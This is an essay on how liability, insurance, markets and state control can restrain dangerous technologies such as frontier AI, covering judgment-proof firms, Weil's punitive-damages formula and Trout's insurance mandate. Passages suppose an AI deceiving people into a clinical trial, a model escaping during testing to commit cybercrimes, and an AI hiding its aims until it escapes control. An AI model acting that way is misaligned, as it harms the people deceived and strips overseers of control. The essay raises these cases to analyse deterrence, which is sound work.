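# Markets and state control as checks on dangerous new technologies

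## What it means for a market or a state to restrain a technology

Some technologies can badly harm people who never chose to use them. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example, biological weapons are another, and many researchers now include advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Both markets and states can restrain the people who build such technologies. A market restrains them when lawsuits, insurance premiums, lost customers or nervous investors make the work cost more than it earns, so that they stop or take more care. A state restrains them when it forbids the work, licenses it or takes it over. The distinction isn't exact, since courts belong to the state. But a company can weigh damages against its revenue like any other cost, while a ban doesn't give it that choice.

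### Prices, harms and rules

A market signal is a price, an insurance premium, a loss of customers or a fall in value from which a developer learns that an activity costs more than it earns. If an insurer doubles the premium on a warehouse full of fireworks, the owner can conclude that the fireworks should be moved without understanding combustion or caring about the neighbours.

Prices leave out externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Helbling (2010) uses the traditional example of pollution in *What Are Externalities?*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund. A factory owner counts the direct costs of production but not the spoiled home near the smokestack, the neighbours' medical bills or the tourists who stay away. Since the owner's costs are lower than society's, the factory produces more than it would if the owner paid for everything.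 Externalities can also be good. A company's research adds to knowledge from which other firms profit, but the company cannot collect on their gains, so it does less research than society would want. A dangerous technology may well have both kinds of externality, in which case prices alone would lead to too much of the risk and too little of the benefit.

Economists have two classic remedies for pollution. Arthur Pigou suggested in 1920 that governments tax a polluter by the amount of the harm to others. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the parties could sometimes reach a bargain themselves. If cleaner air would let a landlord collect $50,000 more in rent, and cutting the smoke would cost the factory $30,000 in profit, the landlord can pay the factory any amount between those two sums and both will be better off. Helbling points out that such a bargain needs clear property rights, low negotiation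 costs and no important facts that only one side knows. It fails for greenhouse gases, which harm the whole world. A technology that could kill people on every continent is much more like greenhouse gases than factory smoke, because the people at risk cannot assemble to make an offer, and many of them are not yet born. Pigou's tax would be hard to set for such a technology, because somebody would have to know the odds and the size of a disaster that has never happened.

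Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, imposed after the harm occurs. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) includes the example of a patient who reacts badly to a drug and wins a judgment against its manufacturer. Regulation in advance means rules, licences or bans that apply before any harm occurs, as when a medicines agency keeps the same drug off the market until the manufacturer has shown that it is safe. Liability lets the manufacturer decide how careful to be, at the risk of having to pay damages later, while regulation gives an official that decision in advance.

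Which of the two works better depends on the activity. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, named four considerations:

- whether the private parties or the authority know more about the risk;
- whether the injurer could pay for the whole of the harm;
- whether anyone would actually sue;
- what each system costs to run.

Shavell thought that societies had, broadly, sorted their activities sensibly, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and putting serious hazards to health or the environment under direct rules. The choice is harder for a technology that could cause a catastrophe. No company could pay for the worst case (lawyers and economists call such a company judgment-proof), which favours regulation, but developers usually understand their own work better than any official does, which favours liability. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use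 of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that a society generally does best to use both, since each fails for different reasons.

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. For example, a nuclear reactor that supplies a city with electricity can also produce material for bombs. Restricting such a technology to prevent its military use also puts its civilian use at risk.

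### Four roles of the state

People who want "the government" to control a technology may have any of four roles in mind. As a rule-maker, a government decides what others may do, through licences, bans and duties to report. As a customer, it buys what others make, as a defence ministry buys missiles. As an owner, it holds property or shares in an enterprise, which give it a claim on the profits and a say in the management. As a developer, it funds and directs the research, whether its own staff or contractors do the work. The American government took this last role in the programme that built the first atomic bomb.

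The roles come with different incentives. An official who forbids a risky experiment loses little if it would have gone well, while a general who gives up a weapon he has waited years for loses a good deal. One government can hold all four roles and be strict as a rule-maker but reckless as a developer. It might require a private laboratory to prove to an independent board that an experiment is safe, while a military laboratory runs a more dangerous experiment without review by any board. An argument that states regulate well therefore doesn't show that they develop technology safely.

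In practice the roles also overlap. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considered what might happen if the United States brought all work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of mental work, into a single government project. The Defense Production Act lets the president steer the supply of essential materials and services and compel companies to accept contracts for the national defence. She suggests that a government could use these powers to take up so much computing capacity that nobody outside its project could train a leading model. The result could come close to nationalisation even if the government owned no AI companies. Whether the powers extend that far without Congress or the courts is disputed.

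States controlled nuclear weapons from the start. An American team of physicists, engineers and military personnel built the first one, and governments have kept the arsenals ever since. Frontier AI, the most capable models of their time, comes mostly from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hastings-Woodhouse calls this a departure from nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, which states played a large part in developing. When she wrote in September 2025, the American federal government had also done little to regulate frontier AI. A 2023 executive order had required companies that trained very large models to share their safety test results with the government, but it lasted only until January 2025. Because the makers of frontier AI are mostly companies, they have customers, investors and insurers who could restrain them, which the makers of the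 first bomb did not.

### The great downside dilemma

Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, argues that some technologies put the whole of civilisation in the position of someone offered a million dollars to play Russian roulette. He guesses that most of his readers would refuse to play, but the gamble looks different when he asks them to imagine being broke and ill with a condition the money could cure. A technology of this kind would greatly improve the human condition if it worked, but civilisation might perish if it failed. The alternative is to do without the technology and accept life as it is.

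People already faced this choice before the Trinity test of 1945, the first detonation of an atomic bomb. Some of the physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They believed the chance was exceptionally small, and the test went ahead. A technical report on the question, which Baum cites with a date of 1946, still called further work "highly desirable". After more than two thousand detonations, physicists can now explain with great confidence why the atmosphere does not burn, but the people who decided in 1945 had no such record.

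AGI is one of Baum's two main cases for the future. It might end poverty and pollution, or it might kill everyone while pursuing whatever goal its programmers gave it. Baum offers a deliberately crude example in which an AGI has a 50% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of doubling the population at no loss in quality of life. The expected population is then the same with or without the AGI, which raises the question of whether humanity should be indifferent to launching it. If the chance of doubling rises to 51%, the average slightly favours launching, which many people would take as a reason to distrust the average. Baum then supposes that, without the AGI, humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from something else. He does not settle these cases, but he concludes from them that desperate people will accept extreme risks, so anything that improves ordinary conditions, such as lower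 emissions or less poverty, makes the dangerous technology less tempting.

The Russian roulette analogy is incomplete in a way that matters for markets and states. A roulette player risks his own life for money that he would win himself. With a dangerous technology, a company or a government makes the choice, not civilisation as a whole, and it collects a large share of the gains while everyone bears the risk of death. Baum's dilemma is therefore also an externality, about as large as one can be.

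### Why trial and error is a poor guide

Societies usually make technology safe by letting it fail and fixing what went wrong. When a bridge collapses, engineers find out why, insurers charge more for the old design, and the next bridge is stronger. This works because most failures are small enough that people survive to learn from them. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that developers can take this iterative approach to AI more powerful than its makers, because losing control of it would be irreversible.

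Some experiments also cannot be stopped safely. Baum's other main case is stratospheric geoengineering, the injection of particles into the upper atmosphere to block some sunlight and cool the planet. The particles fall out within about five or ten years. If a war or a pandemic stopped the injections, temperatures would rise rapidly towards the level they would have reached without geoengineering, perhaps too fast for farmers to know what to plant. The warming would harm people already suffering from the war or pandemic.

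A long safe record is weak evidence that a risk is negligible. Baum cites a risk analysis that puts the chance of nuclear war at between 0.1% and 1% a year. If the yearly chance is *p* and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over a century, that comes to 63% at 1% a year and just under 10% at 0.1%, so a world with the lower risk would get through the century without a war about nine times in ten. Somebody looking back on that peaceful century could hardly tell the risk from no risk at all, though over a thousand years the chance of war would also reach 63%. Market signals based on past losses have the same defect, because those losses are zero until the catastrophe happens.

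Smaller failures can still be useful evidence, since they may reveal a fault while there is time to fix it. But waiting for them creates a problem that the historian David Collingridge identified. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes his dilemma as a tension between the conditions for knowing about a technology's effects and the conditions for controlling them. People can still change course early on, before they know what the technology will do, but by the time they know, too much depends on it.

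### What early writers on AI risk proposed

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed proposals for dealing with AGI. They sorted the proposals for society into five groups: do nothing, integrate AGIs into society, regulate research, enhance human abilities, or give up the technology.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey uses "legal and economic controls" to mean controls on AGIs themselves. The economist Robin Hanson hoped that AGIs would obey the law and respect property, so that people could live on their accumulated wealth as pensioners do. Sotala and Yampolskiy were unconvinced, citing an example from the historian Gregory Clark. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, because once engines arrived the horses' labour no longer paid for their feed. Trade would likewise not protect people who had nothing left to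 sell. A clever enough AGI could also legally talk people out of their property. Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that any such scheme needs safe AGIs to enforce it, so researchers should work on making safe ones.

None of the five groups relies on lawsuits, insurers or investors to restrain the companies that build AI. Commercial pressure appears in the survey mostly as part of the danger. James Miller, another economist, argued that the more developers there are, the more risks each will take, because each expects somebody else to take them otherwise. High-frequency trading is a milder case, in which trades happen within fractions of a second and leave no time for a person to approve them.

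The writers disagreed about state control. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner wanted a federal board with the power to forbid research that put human survival at undue risk, and Grant Wilson proposed an international treaty under which states would regulate or suspend research once experts agreed that there was reasonable concern. John McGinnis thought that governments should leave AGI development unregulated and pay for safety research. Sotala and Yampolskiy list many obstacles to regulation. A single country that refused to cooperate might be enough to cause the catastrophe, and limits in one country might lead its rivals to go faster. Companies with money at stake would lobby against regulation. There is also no clear line between dangerous and ordinary research. James Hughes pointed to countries that gave up biological weapons but, with good reason, kept their vaccine research.

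The two authors still favoured regulation, largely because they thought an arms race was among the worst possible outcomes. They admitted that regulation might prove infeasible, and they put more faith in research on safe AGI. They also thought regulation unlikely in the near future, because most academics did not yet take the threat seriously. The American executive order came less than a decade later and was revoked within two years.

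Their survey, then, barely addresses whether markets can restrain a danger whose worst outcome would cost more than any company's assets and which has no history that insurers could use to price it. It also barely examines why a programme funded and run by a government can escape pressures that would stop a company. And if some mixture of prices and rules does confine a technology to a few developers, who will go without the electricity, vaccines or whatever else it offers, and how much will they lose?

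## How liability puts a price on danger

When a company puts strangers at risk, that risk has no price, but a lawsuit can give it one. How much care the company then takes depends on how much it expects to pay.

### The last dollar spent on care

Suppose that a company spends *x* dollars on care, that *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and that an accident would do *h* dollars of harm. The total cost to society is the cost of care plus the expected harm:

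*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

Each extra dollar spent on care lowers the chance of an accident, but by less than the dollar before it. The total cost of care and expected harm is lowest when the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, or −*p*′(*x*)*h* = 1, since any further dollar would prevent less.

Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. It therefore bears the whole sum above, and will choose the right amount of care to keep its own costs down. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. If the court sets its standard at the best level, the company will meet it, because falling short would expose it to damages and going further would gain it nothing. Shavell's survey of accident law explains that, in theory, the two rules produce the same precautions.

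Under strict liability a court only has to measure the harm, while under negligence it must also find out what the company did and decide what it should have done. That decision is hard when researchers disagree about how to make an AI model safe.

Negligence also leaves some harm unpriced. A careful driver will still hit somebody occasionally, and because he doesn't have to pay for the harm, he drives more than he otherwise would. Similarly, an AI developer that took every standard precaution could release more models than their remaining dangers justified. Courts nevertheless use negligence for most accidents and keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

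### A company can lose only what it has

Both rules work as described only if the company can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that a person with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes him liable for $30,000, since he loses everything either way. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it would never have to pay the billions.

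Suppose an AI company has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm, and a safeguard costing $200 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would save society an expected $5 billion a year (half a percent of $1 trillion), or 25 times its cost. But the company has $10 billion in assets. Under strict liability, the safeguard would save it only $50 million a year (half a percent of $10 billion), so the company skips it. The company would need $40 billion at stake for the safeguard to pay for itself.

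A negligence rule does somewhat better, if a court would count the missing safeguard as negligence. A company that installs the safeguard isn't liable even if the accident still happens, so it saves the full 1% of its assets and breaks even at $20 billion.

| Company's assets (invented) | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence | Is the $200m safeguard worth buying? |
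|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn | $50m | $100m | Under neither rule |
| $20bn | $100m | $200m | Breaks even under negligence |
| $40bn | $200m | $400m | Yes under negligence; breaks even under strict liability |
| $1tn | $5bn | $10bn | Under both rules |

Shavell proved the general result that companies start taking proper care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability. He also found a drawback in each of the remedies. Requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets would shut out small firms willing to pay for the risks they create. Extending liability to a parent company works if the parent has money and can control its subsidiary. Managers who no longer fear bankruptcy may still fear prison, but criminal punishment is costly to society. Compulsory insurance would help most where the insurer could see how careful the company was.

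### Would a trillion-dollar company behave differently?

The leading AI developers have far more than $10 billion to lose. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked whether they could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most he thought commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plainly could. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the answer depended on whether investors would put in more money after an accident or try to get out.

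Trout's figures date from mid-2025, when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion. In September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. That is more than the total harm in the example, but a valuation is an estimate of future profits, not money a court can use to pay victims. Much of an AI start-up's value lies in intangible assets and in its engineers, who are free to join a competitor because California law voids non-compete clauses. After an accident that killed thousands of people, customers might leave too, and there might be few buyers for shares once worth a trillion dollars.

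This collapse would harm victims more than it would weaken deterrence. The owners lose the $1.4 trillion whether a court takes it or customers leave. Halving a 1% yearly chance of that loss is therefore worth $7 billion a year to them, so they should buy the $200 million safeguard. But the deterrent then comes largely from customers and investors, and it works only if they would abandon the company.

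The damages a company can pay are also limited by what the company is worth. If a court valued each life at, say, $10 million, a million deaths would come to $10 trillion, about seven times the valuation OpenAI was hoping for. Its owners would lose no more money if ten million people died than if one million did.

Trout had argued that limited assets were the industry's main problem, but he came to doubt it. Shavell's model includes only the money a company has now, not its future profits or whatever else its leaders want. Trout's intuition is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover accidents, because both men are racing for a market they expect to be enormous. If he is right, liability in general is a weaker check, since larger damages would do little to slow people who would disregard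 $80 billion.

### Harm that never reaches a court

A company that can afford to pay damages may still never have to. A victim must show who caused the harm, and courts have traditionally required a probability above 50%. If a criminal designed a computer virus with one of four AI models, each equally likely to have been used, the probability for each developer is only 25%, so none pays. Courts have sometimes divided the damages according to each defendant's likelihood of having caused the harm, which Shavell shows can restore the right incentive. Often, however, nobody will know that AI was involved. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used a model to find the weakness and write the malware.

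Companies also often escape paying for harm that is spread over many people. A faulty model that cost each of 100 million people $20 would do $2 billion of harm, but nobody hires a lawyer to recover $20. Class actions can combine some of these claims. Another remedy is to raise the damages in successful suits. If a company that ought to pay does so only one time in four, it should pay four times the harm when it does. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, discusses such "disappearing defendants" alongside judgment-proof ones. Multiplying the damages can deter a company that usually escapes suit, but not one that couldn't have paid the original sum.

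Some harms give nobody a legal claim. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor who favours liability, concedes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that no one could sue over AI-generated misinformation or interference in an election. No one could sue a developer either for publishing research that led its competitors to rush, even if their rushing caused an accident.

Delay weakens the threat further. At a discount rate of 8%, damages of $1 billion payable in 20 years are worth about $215 million today, and the managers who took the risk may have retired by then. Borders also weaken it, because a court can order a foreign developer to pay but may find no assets to seize. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes the law on compensation and responsibility as especially undeveloped where AI harms cross borders. And nobody could sue after human extinction or a disaster that destroyed the courts.

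### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

Weil has tried to fix liability for those cases. His law review article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that developers should pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens, when their systems cause smaller harms that reveal the danger.

He first claims that AI companies impose risks on outsiders and that many of the resulting harms, unlike those from greenhouse gases, will be traceable to particular companies. The cyberattack is an obvious exception, but a chatbot that gives one customer dangerous medical advice fits his description better.

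Weil's second premise is that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. If he runs somebody over in his SUV, the court will ask whether he was speeding or drunk, not whether he needed such a large car. A court would likewise ask whether an AI developer had done the usual tests, not whether it should have built the model. Weil would therefore apply strict liability, as American courts already do to "abnormally dangerous" activities. Under that rule, somebody who keeps a pet tiger must pay if it bites a neighbour, however good the fence was.

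Critics object that this could slow useful work. Weil answers that a developer whose product does much more good than harm can keep going by passing the cost on to customers, but should slow down if the expected damages rival the benefits. His answer is persuasive if the developer collects most of the benefits, but a company that paid for all the harm from a medical model and earned only a fraction of what the cures were worth might give up a project that society would want. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, adds that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off if it raised their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety was worth.

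Strict liability alone still wouldn't work for a catastrophe that no company could pay for. In 2024 Anthropic told California lawmakers that it favoured making companies responsible for "actual catastrophes". Weil replied that nobody could enforce such a rule after the worst catastrophes, and that the law should charge for the risk instead.

He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a dangerous drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The harm is limited, but a system willing to deceive people for this purpose might have done something much worse, and its developer couldn't have been sure that it wouldn't. The developer should therefore pay punitive damages, meaning damages on top of compensation, for the larger risk it ran. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*,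 a post in which Weil explains the calculation, gives each plaintiff's share *S* as:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

*N* is the expected harm from catastrophes for which nobody could collect damages. *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's compensation and *C*ₜ is all the compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct, so *C*ₚ/*C*ₜ is the plaintiff's share of that harm. *E*ₚ measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. It equals 1 if precautions that would have halved the plaintiff's expected harm would also have halved the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they would have cut that risk by only 10%. *E*ₐ is the average of this measure over all compensable harms.

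Weil gives the example of a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. With eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths. At the assumed $10 million per life, *N* is $80 billion. A plaintiff who suffered 1% of the compensable harm, and whose injury was of average relevance, would receive $800 million in punitive damages.

How much a developer expects to pay depends on how courts measure *C*ₜ. Weil defines it as the harm a court would have expected in advance, but he then suggests using the harm the system has actually done. Suppose there was a one-in-ten chance of an injury that led to a lawsuit. If courts used the actual harm, the developer would pay $80 billion after such an injury, so it would expect to pay only $8 billion. If they used the expected harm, the award would be $800 billion, so the developer would expect to pay the full $80 billion. But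 few companies could pay an $800 billion award, which brings back the judgment-proof problem.

Near misses, which Weil calls "warning shots", therefore have to be common. Weil estimates that with 1,000 warning shots for each catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, or $20 trillion using Trout's figure of $20 billion. With ten, the limit would be $200 billion, well short of the $1 trillion in the example. An AI system that hid its aims until it could escape human control might give no warning. Weil accepts this, and says that if warning shots look unlikely, governments may have to require approval before models are released, as they do for drugs.

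Companies might also learn to prevent the warning shots without making a catastrophe less likely. In the discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the article, Weil agrees that this is a danger and says the formula must heavily weight how closely each injury is tied to the larger risk. That would help if courts could measure the connection, but nobody yet has a reliable way to do so.

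*N* is just as hard to estimate. Weil suggests that evaluators test whether a model could carry out particular catastrophic acts and how likely it would be to try, then add up the expected harm. He wants the jury to pick a figure from the range of estimates a reasonable developer could have made when it trained or released the model. That range may be very wide. If one expert testifies that the chance of extinction was one in a million and another that it was one in ten thousand, the award is either $80 billion or $8 trillion.

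American courts would also have to change the law. They award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and no precedent lets them base an award on harm that never happened. Weil thinks courts could extend strict liability to AI on their own, but that his punitive damages would probably need legislation. A statute could also set the rule before the first accident, which a court can't do.

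Other scholars would rely less on lawsuits. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability mainly as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) rejects that view. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that governments indemnify developers for uninsurable disasters and charge them fees based on experts' estimates of the risk. The fees wouldn't depend on warning shots, though someone would still have to estimate *N*. Neither scheme would do much about risks that governments take themselves, since states can often refuse to be sued.

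### The law in 2026

Lawmakers in Brussels and California have moved away from liability rules written for AI. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have lightened the burden of proof on victims, let courts demand evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presumed that the AI had caused the harm. These provisions would have made cases easier to prove, but they would not have addressed companies too poor to pay. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would drop the proposal. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* quotes its reason as "No foreseeable agreement". The formal notice followed on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments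 of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). Victims in Europe must rely on national law and the EU's separate rules for defective products.

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which its author described as focused on liability. A year later he signed SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which concentrates on disclosure. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

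Under California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.15, a large developer pays the penalty if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and the section doesn't limit what victims could win in an ordinary lawsuit. This is narrower than the cap on penalties for major incidents that Schwarcz and Wolff describe. As a price on danger, $1 million is very small compared with a $200 million safeguard. Schwarcz and Wolff still think California was right to concentrate on reporting, because nobody can price the risk without records of past incidents.

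Courts are beginning to apply the ordinary law of accidents to AI. In November 2025, seven families sued frontier developers, alleging that chatbots had caused psychosis and encouraged suicide. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) counts these suits among the earliest tests of liability for AI harms. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) describes a commercial case in which Wolf River Electric, a solar installer, sued Google for $110 million over AI-generated search results that falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. Wolf River claimed to have lost $24 million in sales in 2024. Google could easily pay the $110 million, so Wolf River's difficulty is the older one of proving that the search results drove its customers away.

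## Insurers as private regulators

A company that fears lawsuits can insure against them. The insurer then risks its own money, so it has reason to find out how dangerous the company's work is and to press for precautions. But a company that no longer pays for the harm it does has less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance makes a dangerous technology safer only if the insurer's pressure outweighs the carelessness that insurance encourages.

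### How an insurer can reduce harm

Suppose a chemical plant has a 2% chance each year of a spill that would do $50 million of harm to its neighbours. A better valve costs $300,000 a year and would halve that chance, reducing the expected harm by $500,000 a year. An owner who had to pay for the harm himself would buy the valve, but one with full insurance at a fixed premium would not, because it would save him nothing.

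The insurer has several ways to persuade the owner to install the valve. It can send an engineer to inspect the plant and take $500,000 off the premium if the valve is there. It can set a deductible, the part of any loss that the owner must pay himself. A $10 million deductible would make the valve worth only $100,000 a year to him, and the deductible would have to reach $30 million before the valve paid for itself. The insurer can also refuse to cover a plant without the valve, or refuse to pay for a spill if the owner has secretly removed it.

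All this only restores the incentive the owner would have had without insurance. But suppose he has only $10 million to lose and is therefore judgment-proof. Without insurance, the valve is worth $100,000 a year to him, so he skips it. If the law makes him insure against the whole $50 million, he buys the valve to get the $500,000 discount, and the plant is safer than the threat of a lawsuit alone would make it.

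An insurer's refusal can stop an activity altogether. Nearly every major oil port requires tankers to carry insurance against spills and collisions. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used sanctions to cut off that insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's exports plummeted. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives this example and argues that for many businesses an uninsurable activity is effectively forbidden.

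Insurers have also paid for safety research. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* recounts how they funded Underwriters' Laboratories to study the fire hazards of electricity and certify products such as light bulbs. Car insurers later set up an institute that crash-tests cars. A few large insurers can agree to fund such tests more easily than millions of drivers can, and they benefit from safer cars regardless of which company makes them.

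Some evidence suggests that the pressure works. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, cites an American study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. They were already safer than other drivers and became 30% safer still. Trout also credits insurers' inspectors and engineers with helping to halve workplace injury rates in the United States between 1926 and 1945, after the law had made employers liable. Machinery also improved over those years, so it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to insurers.

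### Trout's test

Both critics and supporters of insurance can easily find examples for their side, so Trout proposed a two-step test to predict when insurance will help. The first step is to ask what already leads companies to take the wrong amount of care, and whether an insurer could correct it. The second is to ask whether insurers have the means and motive to do so. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up that could gain if governments followed his advice. He says that he finished the research before joining and that the company did not fund it.

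For the first step, Trout lists these distortions:

- a company may be unable to pay for all the harm it could do;
- competitors may copy its safety research, or it may earn more by spending the money on something else;
- customers may be unable to tell a safe product from a dangerous one;
- one company's accident may ruin the reputation of a whole industry, while each company leaves the cost of preventing it to the others;
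- a company close to bankruptcy may save money on safety;
- it may expect the government to rescue it or its victims;
- its leaders may be overconfident or ignore very rare disasters;
- its managers may expect to have left before a disaster happens.

Insurers can correct some of these better than others. They can pay for research that benefits all their clients, but they can't stop a client from wanting to beat its competitors to market. Trout expects them to set, at most, a minimum safety standard in such a race.

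Trout finds several of these distortions in frontier AI. The companies are racing for a huge market and have little reason to pay for safety research that their competitors can use. An accident like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 could damage them all. Many of their founders are optimists, and he suspects the company most willing to build powerful systems quickly also underestimates the danger most.

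Trout concludes that insurance could help most with catastrophic accidents that harm third parties. Customers who get bad advice from a chatbot can stop paying for it, so the developer already has a commercial reason to improve it. But if a model escapes during testing and commits a series of cybercrimes, the victims may never have been customers, in which case they can't put pressure on the developer by taking their business elsewhere. Frequent accidents also correct a founder's overconfidence, which a disaster that hasn't happened yet can't do.

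The second step of the test concerns the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the insurance market. Insurers examine a few large clients more closely than thousands of small ones, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get far more attention. An insurer can adjust its prices after small claims come in, but it has to study a risk beforehand if the loss could bankrupt it.

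Insurers still fail to reduce some risks. The asbestos lawsuits came decades after workers had breathed in the fibers, too late for higher premiums to change what their employers had done. Criminals change their methods, which makes deliberate attacks harder to predict than accidents. Where the law is vague, an insurer may reduce its losses more cheaply by hiring a good lawyer than by hiring a safety engineer, which is why Trout prefers strict liability.

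He also expects more from specialist insurers, especially mutuals, which belong to their policyholders. A mutual's members benefit directly from fewer accidents and can put pressure on careless colleagues. Competition between insurers can be a drawback, because an insurer that pays to make a client safer may then lose that client to a cheaper rival. A single insurer keeps the benefit, but under a negligence rule it might also prefer low safety standards across the industry, which its clients could meet more easily.

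Studies of pollution insurance fit Trout's conclusion fairly well. Insurance seems to have reduced oil spills and leaks from underground storage tanks, but it did little about frequent, minor pollution and may sometimes have made it worse. But a storage tank is far easier for an inspector to judge than an AI model is.

### A mandate for a few developers

Trout proposes that governments require only the developers of the most advanced models to carry insurance, and only against named catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover. Insurers could not apply their usual exclusions for chemical, biological or nuclear harm or the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would be unlikely to challenge the company that owns it.

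Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse cover much above $500 million. He proposes that the AI companies form a mutual insurer. If they failed to, the government could force insurers to form a joint pool, which would charge more than the mutual. Either body would employ people to study AI catastrophes full-time. He thinks requiring many companies to buy $100 million of general AI cover would achieve very little, because insurers would compete on price and exclude catastrophes.

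Premiums alone might not change developers' behavior much. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6–10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. If a safeguard costing $200 million a year halved that premium, the developer would save only $100 million, so the insurer would have to make the safeguard a condition of cover. A mutual could do so, but its members would be competing developers, who might all prefer a lenient standard. Trout answers that no single company would control the board. That would protect the mutual from one reckless member, but it wouldn't help if most members wanted a lenient standard.

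### The record in cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff argued in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that the history of cyber insurance gives little reason to expect insurers to make AI safer. For years American companies had to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, and many kept quiet to protect their reputations. Insurers had figures only for data breaches, so early policies covered little else.

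Insurers also struggled to tell careful clients from careless ones. They usually sent a long questionnaire, in which a company might report that it used encryption without revealing whether it had set the encryption up properly. An insurer that asked to look more closely risked losing the client. Schwarcz and Wolff report that most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry. Like the owner of the chemical plant with a fixed premium, a company that spent more on security often paid the same as before.

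Lawyers made it harder to learn from cyberattacks. Insurers provided lawyers to oversee the investigation after an attack, and some of these lawyers didn't want a record of which safeguards had been missing, in case a plaintiff obtained it. Without that record, the client was less likely to lose in court but no less likely to suffer another attack, and the insurer couldn't learn which safeguards worked. When ransomware claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums.

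Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Some now scan their clients' systems continuously, and insurers agree on requiring certain protections, such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). Riedenstein also credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that many insurers require it, but say that insurers often lack good evidence about which protections work best.

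Cyber insurance is also profitable. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, insurers' losses were only 32.4% of the premiums they earned, according to figures Trout cites. He blames the later surge in losses on the sudden move to working from home during the pandemic. But insurers can profit by charging enough, even if their clients don't become more secure, and Trout accepts that the figures are poor evidence of how well insurers priced each company's risk.

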